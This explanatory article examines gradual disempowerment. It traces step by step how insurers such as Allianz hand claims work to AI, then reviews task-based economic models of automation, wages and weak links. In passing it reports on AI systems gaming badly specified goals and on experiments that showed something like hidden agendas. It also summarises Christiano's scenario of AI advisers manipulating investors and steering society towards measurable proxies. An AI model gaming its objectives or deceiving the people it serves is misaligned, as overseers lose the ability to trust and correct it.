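# The gradual replacement of human roles by AI, and when a society or a person would stop being human-run

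## What does it mean for people to run a society, an organisation or their own lives?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks that people used to do, from reading invoices to writing software, and they make a growing number of decisions. People usually hand these over one at a time and for good reasons, such as greater speed, lower cost or better accuracy. Some researchers worry that enough of these handovers could together leave people without real control over their economies, governments or own lives, even though nobody chose that outcome. Others think the worry is overstated, or that a world run largely by AI could be good for the people in it.

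A society, an organisation or a life is human-run when people direct it, meaning that their judgments determine its aims and important outcomes, and they could change its course. They need not do the work themselves. A shipowner who has never been to sea can still run a shipping line. Counting the tasks that machines have taken over is therefore not enough to establish who is in charge.

### One claims office, step by step

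In an insurance claims office, people open the post, type invoice details into a form, check the policy, look for fraud, and then pay or refuse the claim. The German insurer Allianz has published enough about its AI systems for readers to follow most of the handover of this work from people to AI, although the examples come from different countries and kinds of insurance.

Data entry is the easiest part of handling insurance claims to give up, because few clerks will miss it. Text-recognition software reads the customer's invoice, and AI models compare the date and policy number with the company's records, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026).

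The next step is for AI to make recommendations. In 2024 Allianz introduced Insurance Copilot, a tool for car claims in Austria. It summarises the file, compares the claim with the invoices, flags discrepancies and suggests what to do next. The claims handler checks the information and makes the final decision.

AI then starts to take over decisions, at first with a person giving final approval. Since July 2025, Allianz has used a system called Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. It consists of seven AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Among other things, they check the customer's cover, confirm whether there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. A person then approves the payment, less than five minutes after the customer filed the claim. In *When the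 storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Allianz promised that under this design "payout decisions are never automated".

In Germany, Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in 2025, with cases passed to a person when the system was uncertain. When Allianz described its Australian system again in March 2026, the human oversight it highlighted was that experienced handlers receive potential rejections. That leaves open whether anyone still looks at ordinary approvals.

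It is hard to find a step that a sensible manager should have refused. Storms produce thousands of small claims at once, and customers who used to wait four days or more now wait hours. In Australia, refusals, which hurt customers most, still go to a human. The machines also catch things that people miss. In its first year, the reinsurer Swiss Re's claims tool produced over 1,000 fraud alerts and found hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had overlooked, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

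The last step is to hand over the rules for deciding. Allianz has not described doing this, but as a hypothetical, suppose the office lets a system decide how strong a suspicion of fraud has to be, which claims count as simple, and when a person should see the file. The system tunes these rules against past results, and does it better than the committee that used to meet every quarter. The staff can still overrule the system on any claim they see, but the system now decides which claims those are, and the staff have no particular reason to notice the others.

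Something close to this happened in the Netherlands with ordinary software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of the country's student grant system, in which officials once had enormous leeway over who got what. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store information and print the officials' decisions. As the computers took over more functions, the agency had to formalise its assessments to suit them. Eventually the system analysts and software designers held the real discretion.

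Students also gained from this change. Under the old arrangement, the head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Officials could also grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had almost perfected the application of the law, but they worried about who would keep a check on the designers. Control had moved from many officials to a few programmers, but these were still people, and a parliament that disliked the result knew, at least in principle, whom to summon. When an AI system works out the rules for itself, it is much less clear where control lies.

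### Four things that people can hand over

When people talk about AI "taking over", they often conflate four things: doing the work, making decisions, choosing aims, and owning the proceeds. In the claims office, the work is reading and checking claims, and the decision is whether to pay a particular customer. The aims include how far to favour speed over caution, or customers over profit. The proceeds go to the shareholders.

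Doing the work, making the decisions, setting the aims and receiving the proceeds were often divided among different people long before there were computers. An absentee owner collects the proceeds of work done by others, such as clerks who make none of the decisions. A judge decides cases under laws whose aims a legislature chose, and owns nothing that results. The insurer Allianz had 156,000 employees in 2025 and made an operating profit of 17.4 billion euros for its shareholders, probably very few of whom have ever handled a claim.

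The distinction matters because people who lose the work lose wages, and perhaps bargaining power, while people who lose the choice of aims lose something closer to control itself, even if they stay rich. Keeping one of the four also doesn't secure the rest. *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes future investors who keep only the proceeds. They own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

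For now, people mostly still set the aims. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that today's systems form their own sub-goals and plans but get their end goals from people. In their example, the passenger in a driverless car names the destination, and the car works out the route and avoids accidents.

I would be easy to take too much comfort from that, because the line between an aim and a means is blurry.

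An instruction rarely covers everything that the person giving it cares about. "Settle simple claims quickly" doesn't specify how much doubt about a claim to tolerate, which depends partly on what the insurer values. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users give AI agents vague instructions and so hand over considerable authority over how to do the work. People can lose some of their choice of aims in this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

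### Tasks, jobs and roles

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A role is a position that carries tasks, authority and responsibility, such as judge, manager or parent.

AI systems usually replace people task by task. Kranthi Nekkalapu, an AI executive at the Australian insurer Suncorp, described claims handling as a workflow that stays the same while AI agents take over tasks within it. In June 2026 the company was about to start using its first five or so agents, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. Its design includes agents that take the customer's report, check cover and calculate the settlement. A claims manager's role can survive on paper, with the same title, authority and blame, even when software does every task underneath.

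Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means that a person does the task with a machine's help and stays involved throughout. Insurance Copilot is augmentation, and the German pet claims that no person handles are automation. Project Nemo falls between the two because software does all the checking and a person approves the result. Which one it is closer to depends largely on what that person does before approving it.

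Delegation means handing a task or decision to another agent, human or artificial, while keeping, at least formally, the right to take it back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that whoever delegates assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

Engineers can build the right of recall into the software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to a responsible human owner and give the agent certain permissions for a fixed period, which the owner can cut short. This protects the formal right of recall, but not necessarily the practical ability to use it. An office that has let its claims handlers go can revoke an agent's credentials immediately, but it will then have nobody to process the claims.

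### How a machine differs from an employee

Much about delegating to AI is familiar, and Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from the study of human organisations, including the principal-agent problem. The person who delegates (the principal) relies on someone (the agent) who may have other motives and may withhold information. They write that most current AI systems arguably have no hidden agenda, although controlled experiments have produced something like one. The more common problem is that designers specify a goal badly and the system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose.

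The span of control is the number of workers that one manager can effectively supervise, and the "zone of indifference" is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. Most people who have worked in a ministry would recognise both. Governments have had a long time to develop remedies. For example, the Dutch officials who handed out grants needed their superiors to approve their decisions.

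Four differences weaken those remedies. Speed is the oldest concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may in theory be free to criticise a machine and still do so too late for it to matter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

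A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing resources, whereas human expertise takes years of training and can't be duplicated directly, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Copying is very useful when the amount of work suddenly increases, such as on the day after a storm. But a thousand copies of one system are likely to all make the same error, while a thousand clerks will make different errors, many of which cancel out or are noticed by a colleague.

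AI systems are also opaque. Wiener warned that designers and operators would lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. I think it is only partly right to reply that clerks are opaque too and that software at least leaves records. Suncorp, for example, sends a trace of its AI agents' actions to a central monitoring platform in real time.

A manager can often guess why a clerk did something, because the manager would have had similar reasons. Such guesses are much less reliable with an AI system.

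The fourth difference is that the machine has no stake in the society it helps to run. Officials and employees live in that society, pay its taxes and use its hospitals, and they can strike, resign or refuse an order. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied the point to whole countries in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, arguing that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the military, and that a state that no longer needed them would be less likely to be democratic. Having no stake also has advantages, since an AI clerk has no relatives to favour and does not resent a student with a car. But this is probably the hardest of the four differences to engineer away, because companies can slow a system down or keep better logs, but they cannot easily give it a life among the people its decisions affect.

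### A short history of the worry

This worry is much older than AI. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day. He called, tongue in cheek, for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun.

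In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in cells and depend on a worldwide Machine for everything. No living person understands the whole Machine. People complain about each new defect, then get used to it and forget it, until the Machine breaks down.

Wiener took up Butler's warning in 1960, arguing that Victorian machines had supplied only power, while the new ones did some thinking. He wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

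In a March 2019 essay, Christiano described a slow failure in which AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, such as higher profits or lower reported crime, until human reasoning can no longer steer society. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the comments, Christiano called this a picture of failure, not a forecast. Christiano's median expectation at the time was that people would avoid catastrophe.

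In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues gave the worry its current name, gradual disempowerment, meaning the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden seizure of power. Their main addition was the argument that institutions have served people tolerably well so far because they have needed people to function.

People could be well looked after without being in charge of their society. Butler thought that they would probably be better off under the rule of machines, in the way that a well-kept horse is better off than a wild one. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise allows that some versions of this outcome could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under the management of benevolent AI systems.

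How far replacement will go is a separate question from when it amounts to a loss of control. A country could automate nearly all of its work while its people still chose its aims and could reverse course. The staff of an office could all keep their jobs and still lose control, if they left the important rules to a system that none of them could overrule.

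## What decides which tasks pass from people to machines?

Whether a task passes from a person to a machine depends mostly on cost. Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks and assume that an employer gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever can do it more cheaply. The task model, as they call it, explains a good deal about which work people lose and what then happens to their pay, but they didn't design it to explain who ends up in charge.

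### Routine tasks and the rest

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why American workplaces that bought computers in the late twentieth century also tended to want more graduates. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and much of bookkeeping are routine in this sense. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "We can know more than we can tell." A lot of what adults do without effort is nonroutine.

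In their model, as computing gets cheaper, firms hand routine tasks to computers and want more people for the nonroutine ones, because cheaper information makes those people more productive. A lawyer, for example, does better research with a thorough search of the literature. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this fairly well. People's routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. Almost half of the effect on demand for graduates came from changes inside occupations that kept the same name, so a count of job titles would have missed that part.

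Machines now drive through city traffic and read scrawled handwriting on cheques, both of which were examples of nonroutine tasks in 2003. Engineers achieved this by training systems on huge numbers of examples, without ever writing down all the rules. The line between routine and nonroutine therefore depended partly on how people programmed computers at the time (the three economists did say that it held "at present"). It is a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do, though the part of the model about cost has held up better.

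### The cost rule

A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine's cost per unit is lower than a person's. The person's cost per unit is W/q_L, where W is the hourly wage and q_L is the number of units the person completes in an hour. The machine's cost per unit is R/q_K, where R is its hourly cost (either the rent or the purchase price spread over the machine's life) and q_K is the number of units it completes in an hour. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) uses essentially this rule.

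Suppose a claims clerk costs an employer $30 an hour and checks ten claims in that time, at $3 a claim. A system that costs $50 an hour and checks 100 claims does the same work for 50 cents a claim, so it replaces the clerk. A system that checked only five claims an hour would also replace the clerk if it cost less than $15 an hour, because each claim would still cost less than $3. Likewise, people can keep a task that machines do faster if the machines cost too much.

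A machine can take over work from a person without copying everything the person did. As Autor and colleagues pointed out in 2003, cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The result also has to be good enough to use, and somebody may have to check it. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1, account for this by defining the cost of using AI as the cost of computing plus W × v, where v is the time a person spends reviewing and correcting for each acceptable result. The clerk in the example takes six minutes to check a claim from scratch. If reviewing the system's answer takes two minutes, that adds $1 to the 50 cents for computing, so even free computing would only bring the total down to $1. If reviewing took the full six minutes, the system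 would never save money, however cheap computing became.

This cost rule also puts constant pressure on firms to cut human review. Once computing is cheap, the reviewer's wages make up most of the remaining cost, and the obvious way to save money is to shorten the review or drop it for easy cases. Under the rule, the person who approves Allianz's payouts for spoiled food in Australia is an expense. The rule leaves out what a firm or a country would lose if nobody remembered how to do the task without the machine.

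### Why automation often stops partway

Building an AI system that is right most of the time is often cheap, but making it nearly always right can cost many times as much. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add training data, enlarge the model and train it for longer, but each addition helps less than the one before. A firm may therefore do best to buy a decent system and keep a person for the cases it cannot settle.

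Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, turned this into a model of a firm's choice and applied it to computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. If people do the whole task, it costs the firm some amount C in pay. With AI, the firm pays

(1 − δ × r(a)) × C + κ(a)

Here δ is the share of the task that consists of looking at things, a is the system's accuracy, r(a) is the share of the looking that a system of that accuracy saves, and κ(a) is the cost of building and running the system at the firm's volume of work. The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes the total.

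Suppose a firm pays people $1 million a year to do an entirely visual task. A system that saves 80% of the work costs $100,000, and one that saves all of it costs $500,000. With the cheaper system, the firm spends $300,000 in total, including $200,000 on people, so it keeps some of them even though it could replace them all. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues estimated a similar pattern from their training experiments. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small system saves about 80% of the human time. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size saves about 91%. For the much harder task of telling 500 categories apart, the same two systems save about 35% and 75%.

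People handle the uncertainty that the machine leaves. In radiology, for instance, a system might separate normal scans from abnormal ones, or narrow a long list of possible findings and leave the radiologist to decide among those that remain. Allianz divides its German pet claims between software and staff in a similar way.

Li and colleagues studied 420 visual tasks in the American economy to see how common this would be. They asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers as the standard a machine had to meet. If each firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that makes up only 10.8% of the pay for these tasks, because most firms are too small to recover the cost of development. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of the 10.8%, and full automation for 2.4.

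Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often where firms will settle in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In their figures, this depends heavily on whether each firm builds its own system or shares one. If every firm in the economy with the same task shares a single system, automation becomes worthwhile for tasks that account for 99.6% of the pay for visual work, and nearly all of that (95.8%) is full automation. The last points of accuracy are expensive to develop, but the cost is mostly one-off and is small for each firm when thousands share it. Sharing across the whole economy is an upper bound, but sharing within narrow industry groups already brings the total to 96.7%.

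AI companies already sell large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as shared services, so the scenario in which every firm builds its own seems the less useful guide to the future, at least for standardised work. If firms shared systems within industry groups, airport security screeners would lose about 24% of their working time to computer vision, almost all through full automation. Zoologists, whose work is less standardised and may involve telling some 250 species apart, would lose about 6%, all through partial automation.

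Visual tasks of this kind account for less than 4% of all American pay, so the total is modest in any case. The survey dates from late 2023, and the model does not cover language or the new tasks people might move into.

### Three effects on human work

A clerk who loses a task to a machine may have more of some other work to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes three effects that together determine whether people as a whole gain or lose work.

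Displacement is the direct loss of human work when a machine does what a person used to do. The productivity effect raises demand for human work in the tasks that machines have not taken, because automation lowers costs and people and firms then buy more. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear that people have an advantage in, such as the programming and database design that came with computers.

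Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude from this that the technologies most likely to hurt workers are mediocre ones, which they call "so-so technologies". If a clerk's check of a claim costs $3 and a system's costs $2.90, the clerk loses the work just as surely as if the system's cost 50 cents, but the ten-cent saving does little to create demand for anything else. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced many people but which most callers would not consider a great improvement.

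Nineteenth-century farming shows all three effects at once. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread in the United States, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% in about 1850 to 17% in about 1870. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy, so this could have been a disaster for workers. But activity moved into industry, which needed far more labour per dollar of output and was creating new kinds of factory and clerical jobs. Labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

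### A hundred tasks

Imagine an economy with 100 tasks that each take an equal share of spending. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is 60%. If firms then automate ten of the human tasks, the labour share falls to 50%.

If five new tasks appear that only people can do, each with the same share of spending as the others, people do 55 of the 105 tasks and the labour share recovers to about 52%. Getting back to 60% would take 25 new human tasks rather than ten, because each new task also adds to the total.

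People can earn as much as before from a smaller share of national income if that income grows enough. If national income was 1,000 at the start, people earned 600. With a labour share of 50%, they earn 600 again once income reaches 1,200. With the five new tasks, an income of about 1,145 is enough. Whether the economy grows that much depends on how much cheaper automation has made things, so so-so technologies, which lower costs only slightly, are bad for workers.

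Acemoglu and Restrepo's general formula for the labour share, s_L, is

s_L = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((R / A_K) / (W / A_L))^(1 − σ)]

Γ (gamma) is roughly the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. Acemoglu and Restrepo write it as Γ(I, N). They rank the tasks, with the ones that suit people best at the top. I marks how far up the ranking automation has reached, and N marks the newest task. Γ falls when I rises and grows when N rises.

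W is the wage and R the cost of renting capital, as before. A_L and A_K are the general productivity of labour and capital, so W/A_L and R/A_K are the costs of people and machines adjusted for their productivity. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1, as in the example with 100 tasks, the last part of the formula equals 1 and the labour share is Γ.

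Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for σ in their own estimates, and at that value the price of machines also affects the labour share. If Γ is one half and people and machines are equally expensive, the labour share is 50%. If machines then become half as expensive at the tasks they already do, the labour share rises to about 53%, because people don't want much more of the cheaper tasks and a larger part of spending goes to tasks that still need a person. (With a much lower σ, scarce human tasks can hold back the whole economy.) In this model, better machines for old tasks tend to help workers a little, and the threat comes from machines taking over tasks that people do now.

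### What happened in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to estimate how strong each effect has been since the Second World War. They measured the change in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. The table gives the results as yearly rates.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
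|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per head of population | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

The United States automated plenty of work in the four decades before 1987, but new tasks for people made up for nearly all of it. After 1987, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10% by 2017. Even so, most of the slowdown in pay came from weaker productivity growth, as Americans benefited less from automation even though there was more of it.

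Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that incentives have partly decided which tasks pass to machines. The American tax system subsidises equipment and taxes employment, so a firm may replace a worker with a machine that would cost more than the worker if both were taxed equally.

These estimates capture what remains after accounting for other explanations, so they need some caution. If an industry automates and creates new tasks in the same few years, the method measures only the difference, and both effects look smaller than they were. A change in employers' power to hold down wages could also be mistaken for automation. The estimates are supported by the fact that industries with more robots and more routine jobs showed larger shifts against labour.

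The job titles that people give to the census are more direct evidence of new tasks. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 titles and adds to it when its staff keep coming across one that doesn't fit. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions and estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 held job titles that the bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

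This number is rough because the bureau does not record how many people hold each title. The economists had to assume that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. There were also sommeliers before 2010, but too few for the bureau to list the title. Estimates of new work by decade can differ widely. Esposito and Zhang report that on this data, titles from the previous decade rose from 3.8% of work in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. They also cite the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used a different baseline and found a fall from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period.

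Autor and colleagues also used patents to test where new job titles come from. They separated inventions that improve what an occupation produces, such as better solar cells for electrical engineers, from inventions that do the workers' tasks for them, such as a mail-sorting machine. The first kind led to new job titles and more employment, while the second led to less employment and no new titles. So new work depends partly on people inventing things that need human expertise, and automation does not automatically create it. Before 1980, production and clerical workers got a good part of the new work. Since then it has gone mostly to well-paid professionals and, to a lesser extent, low-paid service workers.

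### Do new human tasks have to keep coming?

Automation may partly correct itself because it makes human labour cheaper relative to what it produces. Firms then gain less from automating another task and more from finding new uses for people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), this effect can keep automation and the creation of new tasks going side by side indefinitely. But if the cost of capital is low enough relative to wages in the long run, firms in the model end up automating every task. In an MIT brief on the same work, Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is no guarantee that the correcting force is strong enough.

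The model also assumes that people are better than machines at new tasks. That was reasonable for most of the period since 1940. A loom or a mail sorter does one thing, and engineers needed years to build a machine for a new task. An AI system that can learn from examples or written instructions may need much less time to take on a new task, and may even do it from the start.

How long a new task stays with people matters as much as how many new tasks there are. Suppose five new human tasks appear every year and each stays human for 20 years. People then have about 100 of them at any time. If AI learns each one in two years, people have only about ten. Inventors would have to come up with new tasks ten times as fast to keep people at 100, and workers would have to retrain every other year, which few could manage.

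The long record of new job titles can't settle this, because it comes from a period when machines did not learn new work in this way. The fact that nobody can name the jobs of 2050 is also weak evidence. A forecaster in 1940 would probably have missed the mental-health counsellor, and *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

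Early job losses would not settle the question either. Esposito and Zhang point out that a software company can use AI to answer its support tickets almost at once, because it already has the customers and the tickets, while a founder who uses AI to build a new product must find buyers before hiring anybody. Lost work therefore appears in the statistics before new work does. In their simulation, a sudden jump in what AI can do cuts paid hours by 4.6% immediately, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, and they then recover. This is a fair warning against reading too much into one bad year, but an optimist could also use it for a long time to argue that new jobs are still coming.

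Farboodi and colleagues are less hopeful about people's head start. In their model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. Labour therefore "trains its own replacement", as they put it, when workers take up a task that machines can't yet do well. Some employers already collect such data.

Whether machines eventually do every task depends partly on how easily tasks substitute for one another. If the economy cannot do without the tasks at which machines lag, it keeps doing them, which generates the data machines need to catch up. Otherwise, firms may put their capital into the tasks machines already do well and leave the rest to people. But if lessons from each task help with others, directly or indirectly linking all tasks in the economy, full automation follows in the long run in either case.

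The share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, however, at least while the total stock of machines stays fixed. It follows a power law. If it shrank in proportion to one over the time elapsed, for instance, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, and halve again only by year 40. Farboodi and colleagues assume a fixed list of tasks, so no new ones are added to those that people still do. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but people keep them because computing power is too expensive to use on them.

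## If machines could do every task, what would be left for people?

People can do a smaller share of tasks without earning a smaller share of income. If the economy cannot function without the few tasks they still do, those tasks may become very valuable. The outcome depends on whether machines eventually learn to do them too, and whether customers would accept a machine doing them.

### Weak links

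A weak link is a task that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because its rubber seals leaked. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the more everyday example of a computer that can invert a matrix in an instant but still needs somebody to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as its 1970s equivalent, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

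In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a task model of the American economy around this idea. They assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, which makes every task essential, at least to some degree. For example, an unlimited supply of accounting could not make up for a lack of food.

Their main value for σ is 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines substitute for workers are below 1, and σ should be lower still. Trends in computing since 2000 also support a low value. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

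Suppose that a group of tasks which now earns a share s of national income becomes free and unlimited. In the model, national income is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so free software would multiply income by 1/0.98 and make the country about 2% richer. Jones used this figure in a talk to Stanford alumni in May 2026. With σ at 0.3, the gain is only 0.9%.

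If all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP became free, income would rise by about 19%. If machines did 95% of all tasks for nothing and people did the rest, income would rise to roughly 3.6 times what it is now. Further growth would depend on people getting better at the remaining 5%.

These calculations hold the list of free tasks fixed. An AI system that could write unlimited software would presumably also take over work outside the software industry, so the 2% is not a forecast of what such a system would add.

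### How long would the weak links last?

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how many tasks machines had already taken over. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was at different dates. By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, they took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

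The simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year and that people get 0.5% better at each task every year. Automation also helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation.

In one scenario, AI continues the pattern since 1950, when machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which outpaced people by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite before 2060, and the model no longer describes a real economy. By May, Jones had raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13%.

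Workers' share of income depends on whether some tasks always need a person. If none do, the owners of machines end up with all the income. If 3% of tasks always do, workers eventually get nearly all of it, because the machines' output becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes on the tasks people do. If the human tasks dwindle but never quite run out, the split stays roughly where it is today. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so during that time people could tell little from growth figures about which case they were in.

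The results also depend heavily on ChatGPT's count. If machines really took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Some critics accept the reasoning about weak links but expect AI to remove the human ones much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy and similar constraints would then limit the economy, and σ for human tasks would hardly matter. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas help across all tasks, while real firms would aim their research at whatever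 was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

Most of this disagreement is about dates, since Jones and Tonetti also find that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone. The critics are right that a trend based mostly on single-purpose machines may be a poor guide to systems that can learn many kinds of work. But the 2030 date for robots depends on the big assumption that rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work.

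Weak links also exist inside jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating that part can make the rest more valuable. A taxi driver whose whole job is driving has no other tasks that could become more valuable in this way.

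*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a person still holds a given job. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and the job has τ core tasks scattered at random among them, the chance is 1 − β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that is about 65% when machines can do 90% of tasks, but less than 10% when they can do 99%. A job can therefore look safe for years and then disappear quickly. In the same model, pay in the surviving jobs can hold up while total labour income collapses, so good wages among people who still have work are weak evidence that the wider workforce is doing well.

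### An economy where compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who worked with Daron Acemoglu on displacement and new tasks, studies an economy in which no weak link depends on human work. Restrepo assumes that engineers learn to do every economically valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute, the computing resources on which AI systems run, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls the first condition artificial general intelligence (AGI), and counts the energy for physical work as part of compute where necessary.

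Under the first premise, everything can be automated, but automating it may not be worthwhile. To work out what people would keep, Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for the economy to grow, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. Possible examples are producing food and energy, science, logistics, policing and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without such a price rise. Restrepo's examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. All of these examples are guesses about what people will want in the future.

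Economists might expect comparative advantage to leave some bottleneck work for people. Suppose AI is a thousand times better than people at science but only ten times better at farming. It seems sensible to use the AI for science and leave farming to people, even though the AI is better at both.

This works while AI is scarce. But compute keeps growing and the number of farmers does not, so the economy would produce more and more science and no more food. Food would become so valuable that using some of the compute for farming would be profitable. People could still farm alongside the machines, but they would no longer determine how much food there was. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines end up doing at least part of the work at each one. Supplementary work can remain entirely human because growth does not require more of it.

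Once machines do every kind of bottleneck work, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If replacing a farmer would take 50 units of compute, employing the farmer frees 50 units for something else. People and machines therefore add together:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. (Supplementary work that only people do adds a further, limited amount.) Before AGI, compute and labour typically make each other more valuable, as when a better computer makes an engineer more productive. In this formula, extra compute adds to output but doesn't make the engineer more productive.

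For example, let A be 1 and suppose that each of 100 people does work that would otherwise take one unit of compute. With 900 units of compute, output is 1,000 and the labour share is 10%. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and the labour share is 1%. Each person earns one unit of output in both cases, so the labour share tends to zero because total output grows while wages stay the same.

Wages stay above zero because compute always has another use. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

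Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so if a competitive market keeps them in the wider economy, they must be adding at least as much there. This assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone needed land, they would have to bid for it against everyone outside, although Restrepo thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

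Even if the end result is the same, individual workers fare differently depending on what holds automation back. If it is a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually as people move between tasks. If it is a missing algorithm, people whose skills are still needed can earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when someone discovers how to automate their last task.

### Eight billion brains

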